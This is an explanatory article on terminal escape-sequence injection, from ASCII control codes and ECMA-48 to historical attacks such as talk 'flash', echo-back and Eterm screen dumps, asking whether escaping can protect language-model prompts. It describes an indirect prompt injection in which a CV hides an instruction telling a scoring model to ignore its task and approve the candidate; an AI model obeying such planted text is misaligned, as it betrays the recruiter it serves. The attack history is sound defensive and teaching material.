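# Terminal escape-sequence injection, and whether escaping untrusted text can protect language-model prompts

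## What it means for text to be read as commands

Terminal escape-sequence injection is an attack on the terminal, the program in which people type commands to a computer and read its output as text. A terminal displays most of the characters it receives but treats others as commands to move the cursor, change a colour or clear the screen. Both arrive in one stream, with nothing to mark who wrote which part. Anyone who can get text onto someone else's screen, through a file name, a line in a server log or a reply from a website, can therefore try to include commands in it.

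Programmers' standard defense against terminal escape-sequence injection is to escape untrusted text, which means rewriting it before it reaches the terminal so that every character is treated as text to display. They also use escaping for databases, web pages and command shells. Since 2022, security researchers have described a similar weakness in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A model reads its developer's instructions and a stranger's web page as one piece of text, and sometimes it follows instructions in the web page. Whether escaping can help there too depends on what escaping does and what it requires of whatever reads the text.

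### Codes, receivers and control grammars

Computers store text as numbers. *ASCII format for Network Interchange* (Cerf, 1969) proposed that computers on a network exchange text in ASCII, a code that represents each of 128 characters with seven binary digits. Its table arranges the characters in eight columns and sixteen rows, with the letter K in column 4, row 11. The column supplies the first three digits (100) and the row the last four (1011), so K is 1001011, or 4 × 16 + 11 = 75 in decimal, and a printer that receives this number prints a K.

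The 32 codes in columns 0 and 1 are control characters, which make the machine do something instead of showing a symbol. Number 7 alerts the user, traditionally by ringing a bell, and number 13 moves the printing position back to the start of the line. Number 27, in the same row as K but in column 1, is ESC, the control character central to terminal injection.

A receiver is anything that reads a stream of text and acts on it, such as a terminal, a database, a shell (the program that runs the commands a person types) or a language model. Whether a character works as a command depends on the receiver. A terminal shows a semicolon, while a shell treats it as the end of one command and the start of the next, so it makes little sense to call a character dangerous without naming the receiver.

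Engineers call it in-band signalling when commands and data travel through the same channel. The post keeps them separate. The sorting office reads only the envelope, so nothing in the letter can change where it goes. Much of computing lacks this separation. MITRE's *CWE-116*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of a browser's request for a page, `GET /index.html HTTP/1.1`. The web server splits this line at the spaces and reads the first part as the command, the second as the page to fetch and the third as the protocol version.

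A control grammar is the fixed set of rules a receiver uses to tell commands from data. Under a terminal's basic rules, it displays printable characters, acts on control characters, and treats the next few characters after ESC as part of a command. Injection happens when someone who was supposed to supply only data supplies characters that the grammar assigns to commands.

### Two meanings of "escape"

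The word "escape" has two senses here, and they are close to opposites.

The ESC character starts a command. Cerf defines it as a prefix that changes how the receiver interprets a limited number of the characters after it. After ESC, a letter that would otherwise appear on the screen becomes part of the command. ESC and the characters that complete the command are together called an escape sequence.

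Escaping keeps text from being read as a command. OWASP's *C4* (2018), a guide from a non-profit organisation for software security, describes it as putting a special character before a risky one so that the receiver does not misread it. For instance, many programming languages mark text with double quotation marks, and a backslash before a quotation mark inside the text keeps it from ending the text early. OWASP uses "encoding" to mean replacing the risky character with a harmless equivalent. Others distinguish the two terms differently or not at all, and MITRE found the usage so varied that it gave up on a consistent vocabulary. Both techniques do the same job, so "escaping" can refer to either.

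Escape sequences and escaping share a name because both use a prefix to change how the text after it is read. ESC turns an ordinary letter into part of a command, and a backslash turns a command character into an ordinary one. Since the backslash now has a special meaning too, anyone who wants a literal backslash has to write two. Escaping text for a terminal mostly means finding the ESC characters and replacing them with something visible.

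### A surname with an apostrophe

Databases show the remedy at its clearest. Suppose a company's program adds customers to a database by pasting whatever they type into a command in SQL, the usual language for such commands:

```
INSERT INTO people (surname) VALUES ('Smith')
```

The apostrophes are delimiters, markers that show where the data begins and ends. Marking off a stretch of text in this way is quoting. It works until a Ms O'Reilly signs up:

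```
INSERT INTO people (surname) VALUES ('O'Reilly')
```

The database treats the text between the first two apostrophes as data, so it reads the surname as O and parses the rest of the name as SQL. The rest is not valid SQL, so the database rejects the command. This error is accidental, but in an attack called SQL injection, a customer could type an apostrophe followed by valid SQL and get the database to run it.

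One could check surnames for suspicious content, or delete every apostrophe. MITRE discusses this very name and finds both measures wanting. O'Reilly would pass any sensible check, because it is a common surname, and deleting the apostrophe would put the wrong name on record. Escaping keeps the name intact. In SQL, two adjacent apostrophes inside quoted text stand for one apostrophe that belongs to the text; the manual of PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, illustrates the rule with "Dianne's horse". So the program doubles the mark:

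```
INSERT INTO people (surname) VALUES ('O''Reilly')
```

The database stores O'Reilly, with one apostrophe.

There is a better repair, which is to stop pasting. In a parameterised query the program sends the command with a numbered gap in it, and sends the surname separately as the value for that gap:

```
INSERT INTO people (surname) VALUES ($1)
```

When a program sends a value separately from the command text, the database takes instructions only from the command text. It treats the value as a surname, even if the value is valid SQL. According to *Command Execution Functions*, a section of the PostgreSQL manual for programmers, escaping a value sent this way is "neither necessary nor correct". Escaping would double any apostrophe in the surname, and the database would store both.

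OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* lists parameterised queries first among its defences and escaping last, with the label "strongly discouraged". OWASP says that escaping depends on the particular database and is not guaranteed to stop every injection. However, a placeholder in a parameterised query can stand only for a value, not for a table name, a column name or the sort order. In those cases, OWASP advises programmers to redesign the query or choose from a fixed list of permitted names.

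### How a language model receives text

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, numbered units that are often a word or a piece of one. The two downloadable models described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. A language model takes a sequence of these numbers, computes which token is likely to come next, adds a token to the sequence and repeats. *Chat templates*, a guide from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, presents it as the central fact about chat models that they continue a sequence of tokens, just as models without conversational training do.

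Chat software stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. The "system" role is for the developer's directions, "user" is for the person typing, and "assistant" is for the model's earlier replies. Many systems add a "tool" role for material the model has fetched, such as a web page or the output of a program. A chat template specifies how to join all these messages into one sequence, which is the prompt.

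The template marks the joins with reserved tokens, which are vocabulary entries that stand for structure rather than words. *Gemma* (2024), a report on a family of open models from Google, uses a knock-knock joke as an example. A marker opens a turn, followed by the word "user", the text "Knock knock." and a marker that closes the turn. The template then opens another turn, labels it "model" and leaves it unfinished. The most likely continuation is now "Who's there?", so the model answers by continuing the text.

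Other model families mark the same role with entirely different token sequences. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports experiments that put identical text under different roles. Because the markers differ between families, its appendix lists them model by model.

Reserved tokens resemble control characters, and ASCII even has a pair called Start of Text and End of Text. But their rules come from a different source than those of conventional software. A programmer writes a database's grammar into its code, whereas a model learns the meaning of its markers in training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes these markers as structural delimiters that the model "learns to parse". The difference shows when the markers are missing. A database that receives a surname without its quotation marks will normally return an error, but a Gemma model that receives a conversation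 without its markers can still produce coherent text, though very likely worse text, according to the *Gemma* report.

Training also determines how much weight a model gives each role. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to settle conflicts between instructions by rank, with system messages at the top, then developer, user and assistant messages, and tool results at the bottom. Instructions in text fetched from a stranger's website should therefore rank below everything else in the prompt. But the models learned this ranking from examples, and no separate program enforces it.

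Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes it follow someone other than the developer or user it serves. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that instructs a model to score whether a CV meets a job's requirements, then adds the CV to the prompt. One candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as a command. Security people call this variety indirect prompt injection because the candidate never touches the recruiter's system and only writes something the system later reads.

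The hidden sentence is made of ordinary letters and spaces. It contains no ESC, no stray apostrophe and no reserved token, so a routine that escapes special characters would pass it through unchanged. (David C goes further and argues that the whole comparison with databases is dangerous, which a later section takes up.)

### Four conditions for escaping

The cases so far suggest that escaping works when four conditions hold. The later sections test terminals and language models against them.

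1. Commands can be recognised by their form. An escaping routine is a short program that looks for particular characters and understands nothing of what they mean, so it needs a complete list of what to look for. MITRE describes a chat service whose server accepts two commands, one to speak and one to ban a user, and allows several commands on a line with a vertical bar between them. The website in front of the server lets only administrators ban people, but it looks only at the first command, and its escaping overlooks the bar. Any user can therefore smuggle a ban in behind a harmless remark. Adding one character to the list closes the hole. No such list exists for the sentence in the CV, since, as David C points out, an attacker can rephrase a request in endless ways.

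2. The receiver applies the same rules every time. A doubled apostrophe protects the database because the database reads it as one apostrophe on the first query and on the millionth. The rules may vary with the settings, provided the escaping routine can find out what they are. PostgreSQL's current routines take the database connection as an input for this reason, so that they can adjust to its character encoding, among other things. An older routine lacks that input, and it can give wrong results in a program with several connections open. A receiver that kept to its rules in 99 cases out of 100 would be of little use here, because an attacker can usually try again.

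3. Somebody does the escaping for that receiver, at the last step before it. MITRE's catalogue has a neat example of what goes wrong otherwise. A program takes a user name, escapes it for a web page and then uses the result in a shell command as well. The web's substitute for an apostrophe is a short code that ends in a semicolon, and the shell takes a semicolon as the end of a command. The attacker needs only to type an apostrophe, and the escaping routine supplies the command separator. OWASP recommends doing the work just before the text reaches its interpreter. Earlier than that, a program may not know where the text will end up, and a single line of a log may end up in a file, on a terminal and in a model's prompt.

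4. The escaped text stays data when the receiver reads it. Receivers generally undo the escaping at some point, and what matters is whether they look for commands afterwards. The server in MITRE's chat example first splits the line at the vertical bars and only then decodes what lies between them, so an escaped bar turns back into a bar too late to separate anything. If the server decoded first, the escaping would achieve nothing. The database meets the condition too, but only for the query at hand: the surname it stores has its single apostrophe back, and a program that later pastes it into another query must escape it again. With a language model it is harder to say what meeting the condition would involve. A model that scores a CV has to work with what the sentences mean, and an instruction keeps its meaning through any rewriting that leaves the CV readable.

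## How ASCII put commands and text in one stream, 1963 to 1979

The American Standards Association published ASCII in 1963, when the machine at the other end of a line was usually a teleprinter, a kind of electric typewriter that printed the characters it received over a wire. A teleprinter also had to return to the left margin, advance the paper and sometimes ring a bell to fetch an operator. The sender, who might be hundreds of miles away, could control the machine only over the wire, and so sent the commands for these actions as character codes among the letters.

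Many operators punched a message on paper tape and sent it later. Each character took up one row across the tape, with a hole for each 1 in its code. The tape had to hold the commands as well as the letters, because the machine that printed the message needed both in the right order.

### Thirty-two commands among 128 codes

The control characters occupy columns 0 and 1 of the table, so a machine can recognise one by checking whether the first two of its seven bits are both 0. The exception is DEL, number 127, the last code in the table, which consists of seven 1s. DEL was mainly used to erase mistakes on tape. An operator could not fill in a wrong hole but could punch out the rest of the row, and receiving machines skipped any row with all seven holes. The 1968 standard, which Cerf reprinted, says that "in the strict sense" DEL is not a control character.

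Twenty of the other 32 fall into three groups. Six format effectors, such as backspace, tab and carriage return, move the printing position. Ten communication controls manage transmission, and four separators divide data into files, groups, records and units. The remaining twelve include the bell, NUL, ESC and four device controls, which switch attached equipment on or off. On Teletype's machines, the device controls operated the tape reader and punch, so an incoming message could start the punch in the recipient's office.

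ASCII's communication controls include Start of Text and End of Text, which delimit text the way apostrophes delimit a surname in SQL. An End of Text code in the middle of a message ends the text early, just as an apostrophe within the surname ends the SQL string early.

Which codes worked as commands still depended on the receiver. Cerf left it to each computer on the network to choose the character that ended a line. UCLA's computer used the carriage return, code 13, while the one at SRI, a research institute in California, used the full stop, code 46. A price such as 4.50 would have reached UCLA intact, but at SRI the line would have ended after the 4. (ASCII itself lasted rather better than these local habits. Cerf's proposal became a formal Internet Standard in January 2015.)

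### NUL, from blank tape to the end of a string

NUL is code 0, or seven 0 bits. On paper tape that is a row without holes, so blank tape already consisted of NULs. The standard gives NUL two uses, "time fill and media fill".

Time fill let slow machinery catch up. A teleprinter took longer to return to the left margin than to print a letter, so a computer would send a few NULs after each carriage return to keep letters from arriving while the mechanism was still moving. Media fill left blank stretches of tape where an operator could punch characters later, since punching holes in a blank row can turn it into any other code.

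Both uses work because the receiver does nothing when a NUL arrives, so adding or removing NULs doesn't change how a message reads. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) made the video terminals that most later ones imitated, and its models before the VT500 series ignored NUL.

In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language put NUL to a different use, marking the end of a string (a piece of text in memory). C puts a NUL after the last character instead of storing the string's length as a number beside the text. This takes one byte (the eight-bit unit in which computers store a character) however long the string is, but no string can then contain a NUL. According to *ASCII controls v2.2*, a set of university notes, a strict reading of ASCII makes NUL a poor choice, because a receiver should skip NULs and read the rest as if they were absent. On that reading, End of Text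 or one of the separators would have been more suitable.

Trouble starts when one program counts the length and the next one stops at NUL. Suppose a website accepts only files whose names end in `.txt`, and receives this name:

```
n    o    t    e    s    NUL  .    t    x    t
110  111  116  101  115  0    46   116  120  116
```

The program that checks the name stores its length, so it reads past the NUL, finds ten characters ending in `.txt`, and accepts the file. Then it passes the name to a routine written in C, which stops reading at the NUL and opens a file called `notes`. Each program follows its own rules correctly, but the check fails because those rules differ on where a name ends. Security people call this null byte injection. The usual fix is to reject any name that contains a NUL, since no genuine file name has one.

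Storing a string's length separately from its text resembles the parameterised query in the database example, because nothing in the text can change the length. C instead marks the end of a string with a NUL in the text itself, so whoever supplies the text can end the string early by including a NUL.

### The Ctrl key as arithmetic

Keyboards had no room for another 32 keys, so they had a Ctrl key instead. Pressing it with another key set the first two bits of that key's seven-bit code to 0 and left the other five unchanged, so the result was always in the two control columns.

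| Key pressed with Ctrl | Its code | In bits | After Ctrl | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 67 | 1000011 | 0000011 | 3, End of Text |
| M | 77 | 1001101 | 0001101 | 13, carriage return |
| [ | 91 | 1011011 | 0011011 | 27, ESC |
| @ | 64 | 1000000 | 0000000 | 0, NUL |

For these keys, this is the same as subtracting 64. A small c (99, or 1100011) differs from a capital C only in the second bit, which Ctrl clears anyway, so it also gives 3. This is also why, in a terminal today, Ctrl-M does the same as Enter, Ctrl-I does the same as Tab, and Ctrl-H produces the code for backspace, which makes it an awkward shortcut for "Help".

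People write these codes with a caret and the matching key, so code 3 is `^C` and ESC is `^[`. The key's character code differs from the control code only in the bit worth 64. For example, NUL (0) is `^@` because @ is 64, and DEL (127) is `^?` because ? is 63. Early ASCII had an arrow where the 1968 version has the caret, and a brochure for DEC's PDP-6 computer of 1964 already showed Ctrl-C as a small upward arrow and a C.

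Programs use caret notation to show a control character without acting on it. Text editors display files this way, and 4BSD, a version of Unix, added a setting that displays control characters in this notation as the user types them. The notation suits human readers, but a program cannot reliably turn it back into the original, because `^C` may stand for one control character or for a caret followed by a C.

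Unix also attached effects to some of the codes that arrive from the keyboard. A part of the operating system reads them before the running program does:

- `^C` (3) interrupts the program.
- `^D` (4) on an empty line signals the end of the input, or end of file.
- `^S` (19) pauses the output and `^Q` (17) resumes it.
- `^Z` (26) suspends the program.
- `^V` (22) makes the system take the next character literally.

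Some of these uses are close to ASCII's own meanings. Code 4 is End of Transmission, and 17 and 19 are two of the device controls. Others are arbitrary, such as the use of code 22 (`^V`), which ASCII defined as a signal for keeping two machines in step. `^V` escapes the next character, in the protective sense, so typing `^V` and then `^C` puts code 3 into the line as data and the program keeps running.

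These effects occur only when the codes travel from the keyboard to the computer. Code 3 sent to the screen doesn't interrupt anything, so a control code can have different effects in each direction even though both directions share a code table. The distinction becomes less clear once a terminal can send replies to the computer as if they had been typed, as the next section shows.

### Bob Bemer and the escape character

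ESC was meant to solve a different problem, the limit of 128 codes. In December 1960 Bob Bemer, then at IBM, published a survey of the codes used inside computers. The notes in the Computer History Museum's *Published Papers of Robert W. Bemer* (2019) describe it as "exposing the Babel of internal computer codes". A common code would help, but a seven-bit table could not hold every alphabet and technical symbol. Bemer argued that no fixed set, however large, would be enough.

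The solution was to reserve one character for switching to another character set. Bemer and Werner Buchholz described this shift character in an IBM report of January 1960, saying that it lets a sender "escape" to another set. The next character, or group of characters, identifies the new set, and the receiver reads the codes after that as members of it until another shift character arrives. That same month, the committee that would produce ASCII accepted a programme of work, drafted by Bemer, that asked for "orderly provision for expansion and alternatives". Bemer published the idea of the escape character in February.

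In *That Powerful ESCAPE Character*, Bemer recalls a good deal of early scepticism. A colleague, Herbert Bright, wrote in 1982 that the members of Bemer's subcommittee, who all worked for IBM's competitors, had "grudgingly agreed" and after some months became the idea's strongest supporters. John Auwaerter, who chaired the parent committee, credited the escape code with breaking an impasse over ASCII. Both statements come from letters that recommended Bemer for the Turing Award and that he reproduced himself, so they are hardly neutral. But the IEEE Computer Society's biography, *Robert W. Bemer*, also credits him with the concept of escape sequences, along with six ASCII characters.

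ESC, now code 27, was at code 126 (column 7, row 14) in the committee's draft of June 1961 and stayed there until May 1964. Code 126 is now the tilde. At 126, ESC was outside the two control columns, and the Ctrl key could not have produced it by clearing bits.

The 1968 standard still describes ESC in Bemer's terms, as a means of adding supplementary characters. It leaves the techniques for doing so to others, and does not specify how many characters after ESC belong to the command or what they mean. Makers of video terminals therefore defined their own screen commands. On DEC's VT52, ESC followed by a capital A moved the cursor. On Hewlett-Packard terminals, ESC followed by a lowercase l locked the memory above the cursor. *XTerm Control Sequences* (Moy, Gildea and Dickey, 2026) still lists the Hewlett-Packard command among those that xterm accepts. Xterm is a terminal emulator, a program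 that behaves like a historical video terminal and obeys its escape sequences.

With privately invented commands like these, a terminal could not determine where an unfamiliar command ended and the text resumed. Bemer later counted C's backslash codes and HTML's angle brackets as escape sequences too, and thought HTML's method far better because a closing bracket marks where the sequence ends.

### A grammar for escape sequences

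The European Computer Manufacturers Association (ECMA) published a common grammar as ECMA-48 in September 1976. The second edition, *Additional Control Functions for Character-Imaging I/O Devices*, followed in August 1979. ECMA's committee worked closely with its counterpart at ANSI, the American standards institute, whose own 1979 standard is X3.64. DEC followed the same grammar in its 1978 video terminal, the VT100, and in all its later terminals. Programmers now use the terms "ANSI codes" and "VT100 codes" more or less interchangeably, and most terminal emulators accept these codes.

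Most screen commands take a form that ECMA calls a control sequence. ECMA's *Coded Representations*, the chapter of the 1979 edition on how to write the commands, divides it into four parts, each with its own range of byte values:

| Part | Byte values | How many | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introducer (CSI) | 27, then 91 | one pair, ESC and `[` | starts the sequence |
| Parameters | 48 to 63 | any number, or none | give details, mostly as digits and semicolons |
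| Intermediates | 32 to 47 | any number, usually none | help to identify the command |
| Final byte | 64 to 126 | exactly one | identifies the command and ends it |

The ranges do not overlap, so a terminal can find the end of a command it doesn't recognize. It reads until it reaches a byte between 64 and 126, then resumes displaying text. The grammar also leaves plenty of room for new commands, since it can express over a thousand with at most one intermediate byte. ECMA reserved the final bytes from 112 upwards for private use, and anyone may define parameters that begin with `<`, `=`, `>` or `?`. DEC used the question mark heavily.

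If the sender leaves out a parameter, the terminal uses a default. The sequence ESC `[` `A` moves the cursor up one line, and ESC `[` `5` `A` moves it up five.

ECMA's committee improved the syntax of commands but assumed that they would still share a channel with text. Ecma International, as the association now calls itself, describes its control functions as "intended to be used embedded in character-coded data".

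### A colour command, byte by byte

Suppose a program wants to display the word "Stop" in red. It sends thirteen bytes, of which four appear on the screen:

```
ESC  [   3   1   m    S   t    o    p    ESC  [   0   m
27   91  51  49  109  83  116  111  112  27   91  48  109
```

The terminal reads them with a state machine, a program that remembers what it is in the middle of and chooses its next step from that and the next byte. It starts in the "ground" state, in which it displays letters. The first five bytes take it through the following states:

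| Byte | Character | What the terminal does | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | ESC | prepares for a command | escape |
| 91 | `[` | recognises the introducer | start of control sequence |
| 51 | `3` | stores the first digit | parameters |
| 49 | `1` | stores the second digit, making 31 | parameters |
| 109 | `m` | carries out command `m` with the value 31 | ground |

Command `m`, "select graphic rendition", sets the style of the text that follows. ECMA's *Control Functions for Coded Character Sets* (1991), the fifth edition of ECMA-48, assigns 31 to red, 32 to green and 0 to the default style. A program can combine values with semicolons, so `1;31` sets bold and red. Once the terminal is back in the ground state, it displays S, t, o and p in red, and the last four bytes restore the default. Without them, text from the next program to write to the screen would also be red.

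The letter m has the code 109 both in a command and in the word "mother", and the bracket and digits are ordinary characters too. The terminal treats them as a command only because ESC has changed its state. In the words of Moy and colleagues, ECMA-48 "is modal". If both ESCs are lost on the way, the terminal never leaves the ground state, and the screen shows `[31mStop[0m`. Most people who work with log files have seen such leftovers, which have no effect on the terminal.

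The design has lasted. Debian's *vt.c*, the parser source code for the terminal emulator foot, lists the same two states first, ground and escape.

### Commands that carry text

A control sequence can carry numbers but not sentences. For longer material, ECMA defined control strings, which have an opening delimiter, text and a closing delimiter called the string terminator (ESC and a backslash). The 1979 edition defines four opening delimiters, one for each part of a system that might send or receive the text: the device, the operating system, the application program and what ECMA calls "the privacy discipline".

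ECMA left the meaning of the text to agreement between sender and recipient. Its suggested uses for the device string include loading programs and changing the configuration. For the application string, it suggested inserting commands for a program into a file that the program is reading as data. Injection attacks exploit this same mixture of commands and data.

Terminals varied in which strings they supported. Most DEC terminals discarded the operating-system string, but two late models, the VT520 and VT525, used it to set a window's title and icon name. Setting the window title remains a common use. Xterm accepts device strings that, among other things, assign text to the function keys, but it does not act on application strings.

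Like any delimiter sent in the same stream as the data, the closing delimiter may never arrive. The terminal then keeps treating the output as part of the string, and the text the user wanted to read does not appear. This also happens by accident. The Linux console has colour commands that open a string and never close it, and Moy and colleagues describe two xterm settings that work around such unclosed strings. One makes xterm ignore the Linux commands, and the other ends a string early when a common control character, such as a carriage return, appears inside it.

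Terminals differ in what they accept as the end of a string. A parser library in the source code of Google's Fuchsia operating system accepts the bell character (code 7) as the end of an operating-system command string, and its documentation lists this as a departure from the older design it follows.

### A second set of controls

Cerf proposed storing each seven-bit ASCII code in an eight-bit byte whose first bit was always 0. That left the values from 128 to 255 free. Standards committees assigned 128 to 159 to a second set of control characters, named C1, and the original 32 became C0.

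Every C1 control can also be written as two seven-bit characters, ESC followed by the character whose code is 64 lower than the control's. The control sequence introducer is 155, and 155 − 64 = 91, the opening bracket, so ESC `[` does the same thing as 155. The string terminator is 156, or ESC and a backslash (92). The operating-system string opens with 157, or ESC and a closing bracket (93). The two-character form takes an extra byte but works on equipment that can carry only seven bits.

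Having two ways to write the same command makes commands harder to recognise. A filter that removes only ESC leaves 155 in place, so a terminal that accepts the short form would still show "Stop" in red. Xterm recognises both forms, but Fuchsia's library supports only the long one.

UTF-8, the usual encoding for text today, also uses the values 128 to 191 within multi-byte characters. The letter Û, for example, is encoded as the bytes 195 and 155. A terminal that decodes UTF-8 displays the letter, but one that reads each byte as a separate character may treat 155 as the start of a command. How programs should treat C1 controls is still in dispute (see the section on terminal escaping).

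Even so, only 64 byte values can start a command outside a sequence (0 to 31 and 128 to 159, or 65 values if one counts DEL). Moy and colleagues note that a terminal can classify each byte unambiguously as a C0 control, a C1 control or a displayable character. A program can therefore recognise commands by their form, which is the first condition for escaping.

### When the bytes break the rules

The effect of a well-formed command is easy to predict, but ECMA calls the result of a malformed one "an error condition for which recovery is not specified". A terminal has no one to report the error to and must still do something with a byte it can't interpret, so each maker chose its own recovery.

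DEC's terminals carried out most control characters immediately, even in the middle of a sequence, and then resumed the sequence. If a line feed landed between the 2 and the `C` of a command to move the cursor two places to the right, the cursor moved down one line and then two places right. A new ESC cancelled the unfinished command and started another. When parameters came in the wrong order, the terminal discarded everything up to the next final byte and did nothing. According to Moy and colleagues, xterm returns directly to the ground state when it receives an unexpected character.

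Even a correct command can produce different results on different terminals. ECMA's standard did not specify how many values a style command may contain or the order in which a terminal applies them. DEC's terminals handled at most sixteen values and applied them from first to last, so `7;0` turned reversed colours on and then off. A terminal that applied the values in the opposite order would show reversed text and still conform to the standard.

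Programmers often relied on how a real terminal behaved and never read the manual, so some came to depend on DEC's error recovery without knowing it. An emulator that handles errors more sensibly may therefore break old software. For escaping, these differences matter only if a filter lets some commands through. A filter that allows colours and blocks the rest, for example, must identify the end of each command at the same byte as the terminal that receives its output. Replacing every control byte avoids the problem because no sequence ever starts.

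## Attacks through displayed text, from the 1990s to 2008

In the early 1990s, the programs that delivered messages between Unix users did not replace control bytes. One of them, talk, let two people chat by typing. When someone requested a chat, software on the other person's computer displayed an invitation that included the caller's name, copied to the screen unchanged. A prank program called flash exploited this by sending escape sequences in place of a name.

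Quinn (1994) posted flash's source code to Bugtraq, a mailing list about security flaws, under the heading *Wall and talkd pass binary data*. The name field held only twelve characters, so flash spread its commands over several invitations. The first reset the terminal, switched it to line-drawing symbols and filled the screen. Later ones limited scrolling to the top three lines and swapped the text and background colours. The victim had to log out or close the window to restore a readable screen. Users who had switched off messages from other people were unaffected.

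Flash could only spoil the display. Quinn had heard of terminals that would store text and send it back as if the user had typed it, but had looked for such a command in xterm and found none. Others on the list remembered such terminals well.

### Terminals that type for their users

Mossberg (1994) replied that the problem was at least ten years old. It affected terminals with a block mode, in which the user fills in a screen and the terminal then sends it to the computer all at once. Mossberg and colleagues had put someone else's terminal into block mode, cleared its screen, displayed a command there and made the terminal send the screen's contents. The computer received the command over the same line as the user's keystrokes and could not distinguish it from typed input.

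A terminal's reply to a query is called an echo-back, and it arrives as if the user had typed it. Most echo-backs are harmless. A text editor, for example, may need to ask for the terminal type or cursor position, and an attacker has little control over the answer. An echo-back is dangerous when an attacker can choose what it contains.

Newspapers had covered the trick in 1982. Dembart (1982), in *Experts battle security breach*, reported that students at Berkeley had found what might be the most serious threat to computer security "since the machines were invented". The story gave no details, but Stettner (1982), in *Security at UCB, UNIX*, posted them online that same week. The attack targets an administrator who is logged in as root, the Unix account with unlimited rights, on a Hewlett-Packard terminal that accepts messages from other users. Another user sends an escape sequence that makes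 the terminal loop back everything it receives, then sends commands. The terminal passes them to the computer, which runs them with root's rights.

The students do not seem to have done any harm with it. According to Time's *Computers*, they left an anonymous warning in the university's electronic mail. They were not the first to find it, since a post signed WrongLogin (1983), in *TIOCCDTR (bug|feature)*, called their find a rediscovery that the press had misreported.

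In *Great gaping security hole*, a contributor who signed as smb (1982) pointed out that IBM's 3270 terminals were among the least vulnerable. On those attached directly to the computer, the command to transmit the screen travelled separately from the displayed text, so nobody could include it in a message.

For everyone else, Spencer (1986) saw only two fixes: avoiding such terminals or controlling what other people could write to them. The second was "harder than it looks", because an attacker could put the sequences in a file or mail message and wait for the victim to read it. Spencer called these messages letterbombs.

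The VT100 also had an echo-back feature. When it received ENQ (code 5), an ASCII communication control, it replied with a stored "answerback" message. On the original terminal, users could change the message only from a setup screen at the keyboard. But Barnett (1994), who used the similar VT102, realised that a visitor could use the terminal to store a message containing a carriage return and a command, then send code 5 later while Barnett was logged in as root. Barnett began locking the terminal and checking the message every day.

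Home computer users encountered a variant of this attack on bulletin boards, the dial-up services that preceded the web. On PCs, the driver that handled escape sequences could also redefine what a key typed. In *ANSI Bombs*, Palmer (1994) recalled displayed text that loaded keystrokes into the keyboard buffer, most commonly to exit the communications program and format the hard disk. The remedy was a replacement driver that could not redefine keys.

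### The log file in xterm

Xterm could also log what it displayed, and until 1990 escape sequences could control the log. One sequence set the name of the log file and another turned logging on or off, so displayed text could overwrite any file that the person running xterm was allowed to change. If the name began with a vertical bar, xterm ran the rest of it as a program and sent the log to that program. Displayed text could therefore run a program without echo-back or a key press.

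A patch from the X Consortium (1990), which maintained the window system that xterm belongs to, switched these features off by default. Users who wanted them back had to compile xterm specially, and a comment ending "You have been warned" accompanied the option. In a standard copy, displaying text that contained a command to name a log file now made xterm ring the bell twice.

The MIT X Consortium's *Release 5 Public Patch #26* (1993) then disabled logging altogether because of a different attack, which needed no hostile text. Some systems ran xterm with administrator (root) rights, whoever started it. On those systems, according to the CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates responses to security flaws, any local user could use the log to create or change any file and so gain root access. Escape sequences had lost their default control of the log before Release 5 came out, but later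 accounts tend to confuse the two patches and say that the feature was removed in that release.

### Moore's paper of 2003

H D Moore wrote *Terminal Emulator Security Issues* (2003) for the security company Digital Defense. Its disclaimer begins "There is nothing new in this paper." Moore explained that people had been attacking terminals with hostile input for more than ten years, and that every feature described was in the manuals or the source code. Moore wanted to find out which emulators of the day were still vulnerable to such attacks.

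An attacker first has to get text onto the victim's screen, which Moore showed was easier than it sounds. Many network services pass text from strangers to syslog, the Unix logging service. The standard BSD version of syslog filtered out ESC, but syslog-ng and the versions in many commercial Unix systems did not. The Apache web server cleaned up its access log but allowed ESC into its error log, which administrators often kept open in a terminal. A malicious server could put sequences in its replies to command-line tools such as wget, curl and ftp, or in the banner shown to everyone who connects. On shared computers, any user could usually send a message to all the others. Some mail programs could increase the risk by refusing to display attachments of an unknown type, because users then saved the file and printed it to the screen with `cat`, which filters nothing by default.

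Two emulators, Eterm and rxvt, had a "screen dump" sequence that wrote the window's contents to a file. An attacker could choose the file's name and contents by clearing the screen and displaying text before the dump. Rxvt did not overwrite existing files, but Eterm deleted the old file and wrote a new one. Moore suggested several uses for this, such as planting a list of keys that the user's computer would accept for remote logins. The user did not have to press anything. The emulator wrote the file to the computer it was running on, even if the hostile text came from a remote machine that the user had logged in to.

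Terminal developers knew the feature was dangerous. When a programmer proposed a similar sequence for xterm, its maintainer, Dickey (2000), called the idea useful but "generally frowned upon as a security problem". Eterm's developers had disabled theirs in October 2002, but many Linux distributions still shipped the previous version.

Moore's paper combines these techniques in a fictional attack. Jim, an administrator, keeps the error logs of his web servers open in Eterm and has put a screenshot of his desktop on his website. An intruder, Andre, sees Eterm in the screenshot, reads its manual and requests a page from one of the servers, using a page name that contains escape sequences. Apache finds no such page and records the name in the error log. Eterm displays the new line, executes the sequences and writes a file into the folder of Jim's website. The file is a small program, which Andre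 runs by visiting its address. A firewall protects Jim's workstation, but the hostile text reached it through the log he was viewing.

CVE, the public catalogue that gives each security flaw a number, assigned sixteen numbers to the issues in the paper:

| Issue | Software | CVE numbers | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESC allowed into the error log | Apache | CVE-2003-0020 | read the log in a terminal |
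| Screen dump | Eterm, rxvt | CVE-2003-0021, 0022 | nothing further |
| Altered menus | rxvt, aterm | CVE-2003-0023, 0024 | choose the new menu item |
| Window-title reporting | xterm, dtterm, uxterm, rxvt, aterm, Eterm, PuTTY, gnome-terminal, hanterm | CVE-2003-0063 to 0070, 0078 | press Enter |
| Endless loop in the code for function keys | xterm, hanterm | CVE-2003-0071, 0079 | nothing further |

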